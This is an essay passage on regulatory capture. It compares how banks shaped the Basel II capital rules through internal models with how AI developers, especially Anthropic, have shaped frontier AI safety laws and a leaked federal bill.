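The Committee tested its drafts by asking banks to calculate, from their own data and models, how much capital they would need. In the American study, published in 2006, minimum requirements fell by an average of 15.5%. An international study the same year found reductions of up to 26.7% for banks using the advanced approach and an increase of 1.7% for those using the standardised approach.

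When regulators study how a draft capital formula would affect banks, a bank has a reason to give high estimates of risk. These make the formula look too strict, so regulators may soften it. Once the formula is in force, low estimates reduce the capital the bank must hold. Such a study can therefore understate how far requirements will fall, and the German banks did estimate lower default rates when the estimates determined their capital requirements. The Basel Committee multiplied modelled risk-weighted assets for lending by 1.06 to keep total capital roughly level, but it calculated the multiplier from the banks' own answers.

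American regulators were alarmed by their results. They postponed the new rules by a year and limited how fast any bank's requirement could fall.

### Refusals and regulators' own reasons

That postponement doesn't fit well with the claim that the large banks simply got their way. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, wrote a history of the negotiations, *Banking on Basel* (2008). Lall groups it with accounts in which regulators bargain abroad while keeping domestic interests satisfied, and objects that the accord satisfied only the large banks. The objection is fair for the 2004 text, but less so for what the United States did with it.

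In *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) studied lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. Some succeeded, but only under a fragile combination of conditions, and disagreement between businesses strongly affected the result. In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) draws on archives and interviews to argue that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to change its mind. When they did influence the rules, they sometimes made them stricter.

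Roman Goldbach counted proposals in the Basel II negotiations and whether they ended up in the agreement.

| Who made the proposals | Adopted | Rejected | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| American regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| International banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The banks lost more often than they won, but permission to use internal models probably mattered more to them than many of their defeats. Goldbach also finds that latecomers could still succeed if they warned politicians at home, because the Committee needed unanimous agreement.

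Some regulators say they had their own reasons for wanting banks to use internal models. Clive Briault, a senior British regulator at the time, writes in *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, ed., 2012) that regulators thought major banks had become good at managing risk, that the industry had useful technical knowledge, and that the prospect of using models would push weaker banks to improve. He calls the result a collective intellectual failure rather than regulatory capture.

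Briault worked for one of the regulators in question, so his account is partly a defence of colleagues, though it may still be true. *The Political Economy of Basle II* accepts that regulators can be sincere but describes their persuasion by better-informed bankers as "a capture of minds", the least visible kind of capture. The two accounts differ mainly over where the regulators' beliefs came from, which even sincere people are bad at judging for themselves.

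*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses leaked reports of the positions that British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators took on 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks opposed it. Opposition from small banks made no difference, even in countries where small banks together had more of the market. The pattern was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks.

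A regulator who cared only about a stable national banking system should have listened to the small banks in those countries. This makes the innocent explanation harder to believe, though Haselmann and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the possible motives. The Committee diluted or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals, so most survived. Lall's account explains well how internal models entered the accord, but it overstates the large banks' power.

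### Who could afford a model

A bank needs data, specialists and a supervisor's approval before it can use a model, and these cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one. In the earlier example, the capital requirement for company loans with an estimated default probability of 0.5% was $5.57 per $100 lent, compared with $8 under the standard weight. If capital costs ten percentage points more than borrowed money, the model saves about 24 cents a year per $100 lent. If the model costs $10 million a year to run, a bank would need about $4 billion of these loans to break even.

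| Company loans | Yearly saving from the model | Saving after the model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.4 million | −$7.6 million |
| $4.1 billion | $10 million | About zero |
| $100 billion | $243 million | $233 million |

The small bank stays with the standard weight. It needs 44% more capital than the large bank to lend to the same company, so the large bank can offer a cheaper loan. The Global Treasurer's *The New Basel Accord and US Implementation* (2004) reported that about twenty American banks were expected to adopt the new rules. Those banks held about two-thirds of the country's banking assets. Behn and colleagues found that in Germany, the banks that adopted models grew at the expense of those that didn't. The rules therefore favoured large banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

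### From company policies to AI laws

AI developers also had their own methods of assessing risk before governments set rules. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks. California's SB 53 made publishing them a legal duty in 2025.

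| Step | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms develop a method | Internal credit ratings in the 1990s | Safety frameworks from 2023 |
| Firms promote it | The IIF lobbies from 1997 | Public promises and talks with legislators |
| Regulators adopt it | The 2004 accord | SB 53 and the European Code of Practice in 2025 |
| Someone sets the limits | Regulators set the formula and the 8% | Mostly the developers |
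| Someone estimates the effect | Banks, in impact studies | Nobody, in a comparable way |

Economists at the Federal Reserve helped devise the formula that turns banks' estimates of lending risk into capital requirements, so regulators did not rely on the banks' estimates alone. The most worrying difference between bank and AI rules is that AI legislators have added nothing comparable to developers' assessments of their own risks.

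In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, summarises a 7 December post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's part in the bill. Amodei drafted several structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. The amendments reduced the state's power to sue before a disaster. The governor vetoed the bill anyway, and SB 53 replaced it a year later with lighter duties.

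Amodei says the other large companies hated SB 1047 far more than they hate most legislation. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger laws in five other states. Amodei believes the company played a key role in the Illinois law, which includes yearly audits. A company's influence can make rules stricter, as could the bank lobbying that Young studied.

In Europe, independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access. The third draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, which supports the complaint. But developers didn't get everything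 they wanted. The final Code kept outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign it.

Fixed costs currently burden large AI developers more than small ones, the reverse of banking, because these laws exempt most small developers. That could change if regulators began to accept self-assessments in place of default safeguards. Suppose a laboratory trial costs $30 million. Heron's developer would pay that to save $600 million a year. A competitor one-hundredth the size would save only $6 million a year, so it would stay in the stricter tier even if its model were just as safe. A regulator could avoid this by paying for trials that any developer may use.

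### The leaked bill and the election

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

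Under the bill described in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and a federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt the model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

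Most of the evidence in risk reports concerns what a model might enable over months or years, so a regulator could have good grounds for concern and still fail the "imminent" test in court. The rule on payment prevents the crudest bribe, but evaluators would still want to be hired again, like the factory auditors in Gujarat.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

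Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a first draft anchors whatever follows. This is a version of Lall's argument about early access, and it is a strong one, because a congressional office with few AI specialists is likely to start from whatever usable text it has.

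In the December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and its override of state law was too broad. Amodei also admitted not reading it, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). The admission caused more anger. Some critics asked why the head of a private company was designing laws, and accused Amodei of wanting strict rules to hurt competitors that publish their models' parameters.

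Critics attacked Anthropic in October for asking for too little regulation and in December for asking for too much. Asking for either can be a form of capture because, as Pagliari points out, market leaders sometimes want strict rules that keep competitors out. For example, a rule that developers must keep parameters private would cost Anthropic almost nothing and could ruin a competitor. It might also be a good rule, so the fact that a company would profit from a proposal isn't enough reason to condemn it.

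Developers and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well, so the larger budget evidently didn't decide the outcome. Young's finding about banks suggests one reason, which is that a divided industry has a harder time persuading others.

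### Capture, expertise or lack of an alternative

A rule's resemblance to an industry's proposals doesn't prove regulatory capture. Pagliari cites a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss that observers often infer capture from a bad result that incompetence or bad luck could equally explain. Regulators may also follow firms because only the firms understand the subject, or because nobody has offered a workable alternative, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

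| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Capture | Firms win on points that need no technical knowledge, and regulators change position without new evidence |
| Expertise | Firms win mainly on technical points, and outsiders who get the same data agree with them |
| No alternative | Regulators switch soon after someone develops a workable substitute |

Industry influence and the lack of an alternative to internal models each seem to explain part of the Basel story. Lall reports no new evidence by 2000 that answered the doubts the central banks' own economists had raised in 1998, which looks like capture, or at least persuasion. The lack of an alternative is a weak explanation for the rules on lending, because the 1999 draft contained one. It better explains the rules on operational risk, since regulators abolished internal models there once they had a standard formula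 they trusted.

Legislators probably borrowed the idea of a safety framework from AI developers because the developers had more expertise. Expertise can't explain the leaked bill's terms on state laws, judges or who pays evaluators, because Congress knows as much about those subjects as Anthropic does. Those terms seem to serve business interests. But Congress hasn't adopted them, so they are evidence of attempted influence, not of capture.

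SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks partly because legislators lack an alternative, since nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk reliably. That doesn't explain why SB 53 left out the outside audits that SB 1047 included, because a state can require audits without measuring the risk. The best test for regulatory capture would be for a government to develop its own default safeguards. If legislators still preferred the developers' frameworks after seeing a workable substitute, capture would become the likelier explanation.

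### Protections against capture

Publicly funded experts would help most where regulators depend on firms for knowledge. They need enough money and computing power to run their own tests instead of only reading the developers' results. Their backgrounds matter too, given how regulators who had worked at large banks behaved. A government can't avoid hiring from AI companies, but it can require new staff to sell their shares and keep them off decisions about their former employer. Regulators who hope for an industry job later may be less of a problem. Pagliari finds the evidence mixed, and some research suggests that firms prefer to hire tougher regulators.

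An easier remedy is to disclose meetings between regulators and firms. The Basel Committee kept no public record of whom it consulted, so Haselmann and colleagues had to rely on leaks. A list of meetings wouldn't be enough, though. If firms had to publish any legislative text within two weeks of giving it to officials, people who weren't part of the early discussions could object before anyone had put much work into it. The leak of Anthropic's draft had this effect by accident, and the company promised changes within days.

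Somebody also has to use the information. Pagliari and Young found that unions, consumer groups, campaign groups and research institutions made up less than 10% of respondents to consultations on financial rules. The law required Britain's former financial regulator to explain in writing whenever it rejected advice from its consumer panel. An AI regulator could pay for a similar panel of people with no stake in a developer. The British panel didn't prevent the financial crisis, but it was short of money and had to cover every kind of financial product.

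Regulators can expose exaggerated forecasts by making their own. In 2010 the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output by 3.1% over five years. The regulators' own study estimated a loss of 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Lall points out that the regulators still settled on much lower requirements than some of their own economists later recommended, so good estimates don't guarantee a good decision. AI regulators should at least estimate for themselves how much a safeguard would cost and how long it would delay a release.

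Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, which partly replaces the ratification that Lall found missing. They also give lobbyists another chance to change it. Banks, for example, have tried to make Europe's temporary relief from the output floor permanent. If a safety law lapses unless it is renewed, its opponents only have to delay the renewal. A legislature could instead put the expiry date on the concession to developers. It might let developers rely on their own assessments for three years, after which the default safeguards would return unless it voted to renew the permission. To win renewal, developers would have to show that their assessments had worked.
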